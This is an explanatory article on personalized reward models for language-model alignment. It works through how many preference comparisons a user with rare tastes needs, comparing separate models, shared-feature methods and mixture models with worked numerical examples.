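# How much feedback a minority user needs before a personalized reward model serves them

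## Personalized reward models and what counts as a minority user

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a score, which is higher the more likely people are to prefer that answer. AI developers use reward models to steer chatbots toward answers people like. Most reward models give an answer the same score for every user. A personalized reward model also takes the user into account, so a terse answer can score well for one person and badly for another. The evidence about each person consists mostly of comparisons, in which the user picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A user with common tastes needs to make few comparisons, because a model fitted to everybody already suits them. A user with rare tastes needs to make more, and how many more depends partly on how many similar users have also made comparisons.

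### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF, the procedure that produces reward models, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now used alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. It mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to write as rules.

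The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single score. People never supply such scores. They only pick one answer over another, so training needs an assumption that connects picks to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers a and b with rewards r(x, a) and r(x, b), it sets

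P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. If their rewards differ by 1.39, the higher-reward answer is preferred 80% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

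Training then minimizes a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the model gives an answer an 80% chance, the loss is 0.22 when the person chose that answer and 1.61 when they chose the other. Confident mistakes produce large losses. The average loss on a pair of answers is lowest when the predicted chance of each answer equals the share of people who chose it.

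The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the system shows the one with the highest reward. Developers can also train the language model with an algorithm that raises the expected reward and penalizes drift from the starting model. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same difficulty when people disagree.

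### Adding the user

The formula above has no variable for the person who made the comparison. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) calls this the assumption of preference uniformity. When several people compare the same two answers and the reward function is flexible enough, the fitted probability for each answer is the fraction of them who chose it, so the model ranks the pair as the majority does. When there are many possible answers, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard training follows the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how well each does on average against the alternatives. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A shared reward model can either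 disappoint the 49% every time or pick at random and disappoint everyone about half the time.

A personalized reward model adds the user u to the reward:

P(a preferred to b | x, u) = σ(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u)).

The loss keeps its form, and the only new requirement is that each comparison carry an identifier for the person who made it. The term u can be a learned set of numbers attached to that identifier or a summary of the user's earlier comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) models each user's reward as a part common to the whole population plus a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero makes the model a shared one again. Li and colleagues include a similar fallback, which gives a generic score to any user the model has no information about.

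### A population with a rare preference type

Suppose 1,000 users all contribute comparisons. Of these, 990 share one reward function, and the other ten share a different one, called a rare preference type. Its prevalence, the share of users who hold it, is 1%. The ten favour the same answer as the majority on five in six comparisons and the opposite answer on the rest, which are called disputed comparisons. Every user picks the answer they favour 80% of the time.

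On a disputed comparison, the majority's answer receives 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 79.4% of all picks, compared with 80% if the ten users were left out. A well-trained shared model therefore ranks the pair the majority's way, with almost the same confidence as it would without them. Its estimate misses the majority's true rate by 0.6 percentage points and the rare type's true rate of 20% by 59.4. Li and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the pooled estimate lies further from the smaller group, and that this distance grows as the larger group grows.

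| Comparisons | Share of total | Shared model's accuracy, majority user | Shared model's accuracy, rare-type user | Best possible accuracy, either user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed | 5/6 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Disputed | 1/6 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| All | 1 | 80% | 70% | 80% |

The 70% is the weighted average 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20%. It looks respectable but hides that the model is wrong four times in five where the rare type's taste makes a difference. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a more realistic test built from individual users' stated needs, leading reward models scored a similar 70–75% with no information about the user. They could do this because personal criteria overlap with general ones such as clear structure. An evaluator given each user's actual criteria reached 98–99%.

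The shared model averages 79.9% over all 1,000 users, and a perfect personalized model would average 80%. Barreto and colleagues show that choosing an answer after learning who is asking can never do worse on average than choosing before. Here the average gain is only 0.1 percentage points because it comes entirely from ten users, who each gain ten points.

The numbers are invented, but they are not far from what researchers have measured. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. A user who picks the favoured answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat 68% of choices (0.8² + 0.2²), though the match is this exact partly by luck, since the sample is small. People were more consistent when their preference was stronger. They repeated 73.9%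 of the choices they had first described as "much better" and 58.6% of those they had described as "slightly better". By the same arithmetic, these rates correspond to picking the favoured answer about 85% and 71% of the time.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Each of the five most active annotators disagreed with the majority vote on 13–19% of comparisons, though some of that disagreement must reflect inconsistency rather than taste.

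### Four meanings of "minority"

The ten users are a minority because their preferences are rare. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. In one of its datasets, the minority is the 15% of simulated users with the lowest support rate, a measure of how often other users agree with a user's choices. In the other, it is the users who hold one of three preference types, each shared by 5% of the 500 simulated users. Both datasets gave the models 20 comparisons per user to learn from, so minority users had as much feedback individually as anyone else. The personalized models tested still predicted common preferences better than rare ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to minority users providing "few supervision signals", but in their experiments the minority provided few only as a group, because it had few members.

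Other authors worry about users who have given little feedback, which is a separate problem. If one of the 990 majority users has made only three comparisons, a personalized model has little data on that person, but a shared model already predicts their choices as well as any model could. A rare-type user with 500 comparisons is still a minority user. The amount of feedback per user varies widely between datasets. In the sample that Eldagla and colleagues took from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, the median user had 225 comparisons. PRISM, which gathered feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, has roughly a tenth as many per user.

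"Minority" can also mean a demographic group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular countries in PRISM. Before training, it keeps only the comparisons on which the choices of a country's participants differ from a global reward model's predictions. The filter is needed because people from an underrepresented country share many judgments with everyone else. Nationality is at best a proxy for a preference type, because people in a small national group may have common tastes, and the ten users in the example could live anywhere.

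Dong and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They count a user as a minority if the user's choices match the majority vote on fewer than 50% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. In the Personal-LLM dataset, one of eight simulated users qualified, with a match rate of 33%. The test is strict. In the population above, a type that reverses the majority on a fraction d of comparisons has a match rate of 0.8 − 0.6d, which falls below 50% only when d exceeds one half. The ten users, at 70%, would not count. No user counted in P-SOUPS either, a dataset built from directly opposed preferences, where every user matched the majority between 51% and 59% of the time.

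A low match rate can also reflect either unusual preferences or inconsistent answers. A majority user who picks the favoured answer only 70% of the time has the same match rate as a rare-type user who is consistent 80% of the time, but personalization can help only the rare-type user. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this confusion is common because people asked for a judgment will give one even when they have no settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

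For the question of how much feedback a person needs, a minority user is someone whose preferences are rare in the training data, regardless of which group they belong to or how many comparisons they have made.

### Comparisons per user and users per type

Feedback can grow because each user makes more comparisons or because more users of the same type join the training data. A shared model can be trained without distinguishing the two, since it pools all feedback. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that a personalized model must learn about each user from that user's limited feedback, and existing methods compensate by sharing information across users.

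Barreto and colleagues put the difference into a formula. Suppose m people each supply n comparisons. For any given model, the gap between its average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population is, with high probability and leaving out constants and a smaller term, at most about

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m).

V_within measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same person, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons from the same people shrinks only V_within / n, so if the number of people, m, is fixed, some error remains no matter how many comparisons each person answers. Recruiting more people shrinks both terms, and the bound is lowest when a fixed budget is spread over as many people as possible, with one comparison each.

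That advice suits the population average better than it suits a rare type. The bound counts all 1,000 users, but only ten of them provide information about what the rare type wants on disputed comparisons. At one comparison each, those ten would contribute one or two disputed comparisons in total, and nothing in the data would show that they came from similar users. At 30 comparisons each, a single rare-type user contributes about five disputed ones, and on average one of the five goes against the user's own preference because people answer inconsistently. All ten together contribute about 50, while the majority contributes about 4,950 on the same kind of pairs.

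A user's own comparisons and data from similar users can partly substitute for each other. If a user has given only a few comparisons, the model must already have learned what that type of user prefers from others of the same type. Once the user has given enough comparisons, the data doesn't need to include anyone similar.

### When a model serves a user

A personalized reward model serves a user when it ranks that user's held-out comparisons, the ones kept out of training and adaptation, more accurately than a shared model does, and when its accuracy comes close to the limit set by the user's own consistency. Dong and colleagues call the gap between the shared model's accuracy and this limit the room for personalization. In the example, the room runs from 70% to 80% for a rare-type user, while a majority user has none. The standard test splits each user's comparisons into one set from which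 the model infers the user's preferences and another on which it predicts them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, uses this test.

A personalized model can beat the shared model and still not serve a minority user well. Suppose it raises accuracy for a rare-type user from 70% to 75%, with no change on undisputed comparisons. It is then right on half of the disputed ones, which is no better than chance. If overall accuracy rose to 79% instead, it would be right on 74% of them.

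Eldagla and colleagues tested the first condition directly. After fitting their model to 200 users of Community Alignment, they set all the personal deviations to zero and found that accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with a spread of about 0.2 points between runs. The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In an artificial population with sharply opposed tastes, a user's own fitted reward predicted 91% of held-out comparisons, while a single reward for everybody predicted 52%. The null result is therefore evidence against large personal effects in that dataset, at least ones this method could recover. It is weak evidence about rare types, because in the population of 1,000 even a perfect personal term would raise the average by only 0.1 points, too little to detect in an average over all users. The criterion therefore has to apply to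 each user, or at least to each type.

The limit is harder to measure than the shared model's score because measuring consistency requires asking people the same question twice, and few datasets include such repeats. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably does not exceed 90%. Inconsistency is also not always random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer 75% of the time has a real, if weak, preference, but warn that choices can also depend on the wording or the order in which the answers appear. A model that learned a user's habit of choosing the first answer could do better on held-out comparisons without serving that user any better.

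Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, who are usually built to answer consistently. If the users in the example also did so, the highest possible accuracy would be 100%, and the shared model would score 83% for the rare type while getting every disputed comparison wrong. Any one disputed comparison would then reveal the user's type with certainty, so experiments on such users will tend to show a personalized model succeeding with fewer comparisons than real people would have to make.

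## Learning from a small group's own comparisons and from features shared with others

If a developer already knows which ten of the 1,000 users hold the rare preference type, they can train one reward model on those ten users' comparisons and another on everyone else's. The users in each group agree with one another, so the Bradley–Terry model fits each group, and the majority can't outvote the ten. However, the ten must then supply enough comparisons to train a whole reward model. Reusing features learned from other users reduces how many comparisons they must make, but only if those features capture what the ten care about.

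### A separate reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early case for separate models. Because pooled training averages the groups' choice probabilities, they can derive a minimum distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of a group's own reward:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D.

Here η is the group's share of the data, and D is the maximum length of the feature vectors that describe answers. The term ε measures how unusual the group is, defined as how much its choice probabilities differ from some reference group's, minus the largest such difference for any other group. In the population of 1,000, the majority chooses its preferred answer to a disputed comparison 80% of the time and the rare type chooses that answer 20% of the time, so ε is 0.6. The minimum distance is then 0.149/D for the rare type and 0.0015/D for the majority,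 99 times smaller.

The formula describes a pooled model with unlimited data, so it does not include the number of comparisons, and collecting more feedback can't remove the distance. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, and they derive a similar limit on how well a language model trained on the pooled reward can satisfy the group. The result applies only when ε is positive. That is always true when there are two groups that disagree, but it can fail when there are more. If a rare type's tastes lie between those of two larger groups, it may not be the furthest from any group, and the result then does not apply to it.

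To measure the effect, they used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with opposed preferences, trained a shared reward model on both groups' data, and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Minority's share | Shared model's accuracy, majority | Shared model's accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% |
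| 10:1 | 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Minority accuracy falls mostly as soon as one group outnumbers the other. It drops by about 22 points when the minority shrinks from half of the users to a third, and by only 7 more when it shrinks to a tenth, as expected if the pooled model ranks disputed pairs the majority's way. Accuracy below 50% also suggests that these groups disagree on more than half of the comparisons, whereas the rare type in the running example disagrees with the majority on one in six.

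The paper's overall accuracy at 10:1, 56.8%, is an unweighted average of the two groups' accuracies. Weighting the groups by size would give 68.9%, almost the same as the 68.6% at 1:1, which would hide the minority's loss. All these figures are for the shared model, so they don't show how accurate a separate model would be for a small group.

Developers often don't know which group each user belongs to. In that case, MaxMin-RLHF starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each user to the model that gives their choices, taken together, the highest probability, then retrains each model on its assigned users' comparisons, and repeats both steps. In a test with 60 simulated users split evenly between two types, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Other methods give each user a probability of belonging to each group. With either approach, a group of ten users among 1,000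 is harder to find than a group of 30 among 60.

Once the reward models exist, a system that knows who is asking can use the model for that person's group. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains one language model for everybody, and looks for the one that maximizes

(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model),

where β sets the penalty for drift. At each training step the algorithm computes every group's expected reward, picks the group with the lowest, and adjusts the language model to raise it. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off fare.

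In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A language model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote positive, short reviews. A review can easily be both, so the test did not require a compromise between the two groups.

In a larger test with opposed preferences, GPT-4 compared answers to 50 prompts. MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture, the win rates were 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. But the paper describes evenly sized groups for MaxMin-RLHF, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mixture, which had win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. Neither comparison tests a separate reward model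 trained on little data. The worst-group rule can give the most influence to the reward model with the least data, and training then pushes the language model towards that reward model's errors.

### How many comparisons a separate model needs

The size of those errors depends on how many numbers the model must learn. Suppose a language model turns each prompt and answer into d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then has to estimate d weights. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use an earlier result for this setting. If a group supplies N comparisons, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error is at most about

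√(d / N).

The error here is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the estimated and true reward gaps, over pairs like the ones the group compared. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons.

If each of the 1,000 users makes 20 comparisons, the ten rare-type users supply 200 in total and the majority supply 19,800. For d features and N comparisons, √(d/N) is about ten times larger for the rare type, regardless of the number of features. With 50 features, it is 0.5 for the rare type and 0.05 for the majority.

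Converting this to a number of comparisons requires the missing constant. For people who pick their favoured answer 80% of the time, the standard large-sample approximation for this kind of regression gives a typical error of √(d / (0.8 × 0.2 × N)), or 2.5 × √(d/N). The true reward gap in the example is 1.39 on every pair. If the typical error is half of that and errors are roughly normal, the model ranks about 2% of pairs the wrong way, and its accuracy is 78.6% out of a possible 80%. Reaching that accuracy takes about 13 comparisons per feature.

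| Features | Typical error, rare type (200 comparisons) | Typical error, majority (19,800 comparisons) | Comparisons needed from each of the ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 65 |
| 768 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 1,000 |

The last row uses the width of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model that both papers used in their film-review tests. That row's figure for the rare type shows only that estimation has failed, because with 768 weights and 200 comparisons, many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly but disagree about new pairs. Adding a penalty that keeps the weights small makes the estimate more stable but adds no information about what the ten users want. The approximation is rough whenever there are few comparisons per feature, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude.

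Only the group's total number of comparisons matters in this calculation. Ten users with 65 comparisons each are as useful as 65 users with ten each, because everyone in the group has the same reward function and the developer knows who belongs to it. If tastes vary within the group, the formula from Barreto and colleagues applies again, and recruiting more people helps more than collecting more comparisons from the same people.

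Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The minority needed a share of about 20% before its results came near the majority's. That threshold is probably specific to their dataset. The error depends on how many comparisons the group supplies, whatever its share, so a group with a 1% share of a dataset 20 times larger should do about as well as the 20% minority did here.

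Separate training also leaves useful data unused. The ten users agree with the majority on five comparisons in six, and the majority's 19,800 comparisons already show what people prefer in those cases. A separate model has to learn these shared preferences again from about 167 of the ten users' comparisons. Only the remaining 33 or so concern the pairs on which their type differs.

### Features learned from everyone

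SharedRep-RLHF keeps the groups but builds their rewards from common parts. It writes the d weights of group u as

θ_u = B w_u,

where B is a table with d rows and K columns that all groups share, and w_u is a list of K weights belonging to the group. Each column of B defines a base reward, so a group's reward is a mixture of K base rewards. One base reward might favour short answers and another technical detail, though learned ones needn't have such tidy meanings. In SharedRep-RLHF the K weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

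If the base rewards are already known, the small group's comparisons are needed only to estimate its K weights. At 13 comparisons per weight, five weights take about 65 comparisons, which the ten users could provide with seven each or one user could provide alone. Shared features are attractive for a rare type mainly because they reduce the comparisons needed from hundreds or thousands to dozens.

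Mukherjee and colleagues go further, stating that the error for every group falls as √(d/N), where N now counts the whole dataset. For the rare type, N would rise from 200 to 20,000 and the bound would become ten times smaller. The result can't be right as stated, because it has no term for the group's own comparisons. It would give the same guarantee to a group that had made none, even though nothing would then determine that group's weights. The proof seems to go wrong where it takes one group's error outside a sum over all groups, although each group has a different error. A valid bound needs a second term for the error in learning the group's weights from its own data.

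The factorization also has a problem when there are few groups. With two groups and two base rewards, one base reward can equal the majority's reward and the other the minority's. The factorization then doesn't restrict the two groups' rewards, and the best fit to the data is the same as with two separate models. The experiments in *SharedRep-RLHF* had two groups and used K = 2 or K = 16. Any advantage in those experiments must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as how gradual training changes a layer that both groups use.

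In two main experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues trained language models with the worst-group rule, using either separate reward models or shared features, and recorded the minority's average score. In the first experiment, the majority wanted short film reviews, and the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the second, the models answered grade-school maths problems. Correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores, and the rest was brevity for the majority and detailed, Socratic explanation for the minority.

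| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A language model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. On reviews, when the minority's share was 1%, sharing features closed 44% of the gap between the separate models' score and 0.808. On maths, shared features did better than separate models up to a 10% share and worse at 15% and 20%. Separate models may overtake shared ones once the minority has enough data.

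In the maths results, separate models did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% or 10% one, and the score with shared features gradually fell as the minority grew. A shortage of minority data can't explain either pattern, so scores probably vary between repeated training runs by more than the reported margins of a few thousandths.

The minority's scores also include things the majority wants, brevity in one test and correctness in the other. A reward model could raise these scores by getting better at the shared preferences, without learning anything about what the minority alone wants. The experiments are therefore better evidence that sharing helps on comparisons where the groups agree than that it helps where they disagree.

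### Separate weights for each user

Sharing saves more feedback when users far outnumber base rewards and each user has their own weights. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as an ideal point in a learned space and scores an answer higher the closer it lies to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes. The model learns the space and the prototypes from everyone's comparisons, and only the K weights from each user's own.

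They prove a bound for a simplified version in which the map into the space is linear and the compared items are random. If m users make n comparisons each, the average excess error, compared with the best model of this form, is at most about

√((d² + Kd + Km) / (mn)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The terms d² and Kd are the cost of learning the space and the prototypes, which all mn comparisons share. The term Km counts the users' weights. When there are at least about d² users, the bound simplifies to √(K/n), whereas earlier work without prototypes gave √(d/n). The number of comparisons that each user must make then depends on K, which may be five, and no longer on d, which may be hundreds.

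This guarantee is limited in two ways for a rare type. First, a population of 1,000 users meets the d² requirement only up to about 31 features, and 768 features would require about 590,000 users. Second, the bound covers only the average over all users. In the running example, a shared model's average accuracy is already within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible, so a model with a very small average error can still fail all ten rare-type users.

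Chen and colleagues also give a bound for a new user, whose n comparisons determine only that user's weights:

√((d² + dK²) / m) + √(K / n).

The first term is the error in the space and the prototypes. It shrinks as more people take part in training, but the new user can't reduce it. The second term is the error from learning the weights, and the bound in *SharedRep-RLHF* has no such term. Like that bound, this one is an average over new users drawn from the same population as the training users.

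In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a majority of simulated users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. An earlier personalized method was about 55% accurate, no better than a shared model. In simulations with random prototypes, new users needed about 40 comparisons to approach the accuracy for training users.

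The Reddit test is a favourable case because length is easy to measure, two prototypes are enough to describe everyone, and the training data contained both preferences. The reported accuracy also combines minority and majority users.

Chen and colleagues found that PAL could beat the previous best model on a dataset of real people's choices between images even with a single prototype, meaning without personalization. They suspect that strict instructions had made the annotators judge alike. PAL's gains on that dataset are therefore not evidence that sharing helps people with different tastes.

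*LoRe* (2025) uses the same idea, which it calls low-rank reward modelling. Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer. The table has rank K if every row is a mixture of the same K rows. LoRe learns K such base rewards and, for each user, a small set of weights for mixing them. It predicted preferences better than the methods it was compared with, including for new users, and remained effective as the number of users grew.

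Training picks the base rewards that most reduce the average loss, so rare tastes are likely to be left out when K is too small to cover every taste in the population. In the population of 1,000, giving the rare type its own base reward lowers the average loss by about 0.0014, or 0.3%. If 20% of users held the same preferences, the reduction would be 0.021, about 15 times as large.

### When the shared features miss what a rare type wants

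Suppose the learned features contain nothing that distinguishes disputed pairs from undisputed ones. A rare-type user picks the answer the majority favours in 70% of all comparisons. As this user's comparisons accumulate, weights that are free to vary settle on a reward that gives the majority's answer a 70% chance on every pair. This is the same reward the model would fit to a majority user who answers less consistently. It ranks answers the same way the shared model does, so accuracy stays at 70% however many comparisons the user makes.

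PAL restricts the weights so that each user is a weighted average of the learned prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it will not generalize to new users who fall outside the set of these averages, called the convex hull. If the prototypes correspond to ideal lengths of 100 and 300 words, the model can place a user anywhere between the two, but it treats someone who wants 20 words as wanting 100. Allowing negative weights would solve this because the features already describe length, but it would not help a user who cares about something the features don't describe.

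If the base rewards omit something a rare type of user cares about, the developer can add one more base reward and retrain the features with that type's comparisons included. But the new base reward has d entries, and only comparisons from people who care about it help estimate them. Learning it therefore takes about as many comparisons as training a separate model, roughly 13 per feature.

In the population of 1,000, this is hard to avoid because the 990 majority users share one reward function. They can teach the model only one base reward, and it needs a different one for the disputed comparisons. The ten would gain more from sharing if the other users differed among themselves. If some of the 990 cared about brevity and others about technical detail, the model could learn both features from them. A rare group that wanted short, technical answers would then need to give only enough feedback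 for the model to learn how to weight those features. A user can have an unusual combination of tastes and still need to give little feedback, provided each taste is common enough for the model to have learned it from others.

### How a direction's prevalence affects learning

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to state exactly how varied the users must be. In this model a user's reward is again a weighted sum of K shared features, and the learner must estimate both the features and the weights. Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system shows the answer it ranks highest instead of the one the user would like best. Kang averages regret over users, weighting each by how often they appear.

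The central quantity is a K × K matrix,

G = Σ ρ_i λ_i λ_iᵀ,

where λ_i is the list of user i's weights, ρ_i is how often that user appears, and the sum runs over all users. Suppose the model's features for some answer are wrong by g, a list of K errors. The resulting squared error in the reward, averaged over users, is gᵀGg. If this is zero, the error affects nobody's reward, so no comparison can reveal it.

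Kang considers alternative models in which the users' weights are almost correct but the features are wrong enough to change which answers people see and cause a fixed amount of regret. The user-diversity condition requires the average of gᵀGg to stay above a fixed positive number for all these models. It holds whenever G has full rank, meaning the users' weights together cover every direction in the feature space.

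When the condition holds, a simple learner keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs, by refitting the model to all past comparisons and favouring the answers that currently score highest. With a dataset collected in advance, the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε). If the condition fails, the total regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. These results assume that each user's best answer beats the second best by some minimum margin.

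Kang presents the diversity condition as both necessary and sufficient, but two of the paper's theorems together seem to imply that it holds whenever the background assumptions do. One shows that, under those assumptions alone, any model with substantial regret has a clearly higher loss than the true model. The other shows that this gap in loss is equivalent to the diversity condition. The practical question is then how large the gap is, since its size determines how many comparisons the learner needs.

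The size of the gap is where prevalence comes in. Take two features, and suppose that everybody gives the first a weight of 1, while only the ten rare-type users give any weight to the second, also 1. Then

G = 0.99 × [1 0; 0 0] + 0.01 × [1 1; 1 1] = [1 0.01; 0.01 0.01],

with semicolons separating the rows. The matrix has full rank, so the condition holds even though 99% of users ignore the second feature. But an error of size g in the first feature adds g² to the average squared error in the reward, and the same error in the second adds only 0.01g². If half the users cared about the second feature, it would add 0.5g².

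A direction held by 1% of users therefore satisfies the theorem's conditions but contributes very little to the matrix. In Kang's bound, the number of rounds with substantial regret grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in loss, so if the gap shrinks a hundredfold, the bound can grow 10,000-fold. The actual increase is probably closer to a hundredfold, because one comparison in a hundred comes from someone who cares about the feature. This extension of the theorem to rare types is an inference that Kang neither states nor tests.

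Kang's main simulation had ten users with randomly drawn weights who appeared equally often, so each made up 10% of the population. Total regret levelled off in all three runs, but in one the system was still making occasional mistakes at round 379,720 of 400,000, after almost 38,000 comparisons per user. The standard was demanding because the system had to find each user's favourite among 100 answers to each prompt.

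## Finding a rare preference type with mixture models

A developer may have no record of which users want the same things. A mixture reward model tries to infer this from the comparisons. It assumes that the population consists of K preference types, each with its own reward function r_k and its own prevalence η_k, and that the data don't show who belongs to which. If a user makes n comparisons, the model gives those choices the joint probability

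Σ_k η_k × P_k(choice 1) × P_k(choice 2) × … × P_k(choice n),

where P_k is the Bradley–Terry probability under r_k. A user keeps the same type throughout, so each product contains all of that user's choices, and a pattern across many comparisons can reveal a type that no single comparison would. Once the model has learned the K rewards, a user's comparisons only have to show which of them fits.

### Assigning users and refitting rewards

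Expectation–maximization, the standard way to fit a mixture, alternates between guessing each user's type and refitting the rewards. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine it with direct preference optimization and call the result EM-DPO. They train K copies of a language model, one per type, and the probabilities that each copy gives to answers imply a reward. The first step computes the probability that user i belongs to type k:

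γ_ik = η_k ∏_j P_k(choice ij) / Σ_l η_l ∏_j P_l(choice ij),

where choice ij is the user's j-th choice. This is Bayes' rule, with the prevalence as the starting guess. The second step sets each η_k to the average of γ_ik over all users and retrains copy k on everybody's comparisons, giving user i's comparisons the weight γ_ik. The two steps then repeat. MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, puts each user wholly in one group.

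The formula assumes that the prompts a user sees don't depend on the user's type. The result also depends on how the K copies are initialized. If they start out identical, every user gets a probability of 1/K for every type, and the copies keep learning the same thing. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore first cluster the users with a simpler method. This clustering tends to follow the largest differences in the data, so it will rarely isolate ten users in 1,000.

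### How much evidence one comparison provides

Suppose both rewards in the population of 1,000 are known, and the model only has to infer a user's type. The odds that the user is the rare type start at 1 to 99. Each choice the user makes multiplies those odds by the probability of that choice under the rare type's reward, divided by its probability under the majority's. Taking natural logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, with evidence measured in nats.

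An undisputed comparison adds nothing, because both types choose alike. On a disputed comparison, picking the rare type's favoured answer adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats, and picking the other answer subtracts 1.39. A rare-type user does the first 80% of the time, so the average gain is

0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats.

At 1% prevalence, the prior log-odds against the rare type are ln(99) = 4.6 nats. A rare-type user therefore needs about 5.5 disputed comparisons to reach even odds, or 33 comparisons in all, since one in six is disputed. At even odds, the model's predictions on disputed pairs switch from the majority's answer to the rare type's. Reaching 95% probability takes another 2.9 nats, for a total of about nine disputed comparisons, or 54 comparisons in all.

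These are averages, and individual users' results will vary by chance. The probability that a user is the rare type depends on how many more times they have picked the rare type's answer than the majority's on disputed pairs. A lead of three gives a probability of 39%, and a lead of four gives 72%. In the next table, a user counts as rare-type once this probability passes 50%.

| Comparisons per user | Disputed | Rare-type users found, of 10 | Majority users misassigned, of 990 | Accuracy for the rare type |
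|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 74.1% |
| 36 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 76.6% |
| 48 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 78.0% |
| 60 | 10 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 78.8% |
| 72 | 12 | 9.3 | 0.6 | 79.3% |

Finding nine of the ten users thus takes about twice as many comparisons as the average user needs for even odds.

Prevalence has a fairly mild effect because the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the type's rarity. Reaching even odds that a user holds the type takes 50 comparisons if 0.1% of users hold it and 16 if 10% do. Consistency matters more, since even odds take 23 comparisons at the 85% consistency that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies for strong preferences and 73 at the 71% it implies for weak ones. A developer who knew which pairs were disputed could ask about only those and would need just five or six comparisons.

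### Learning the rare type's reward at the same time

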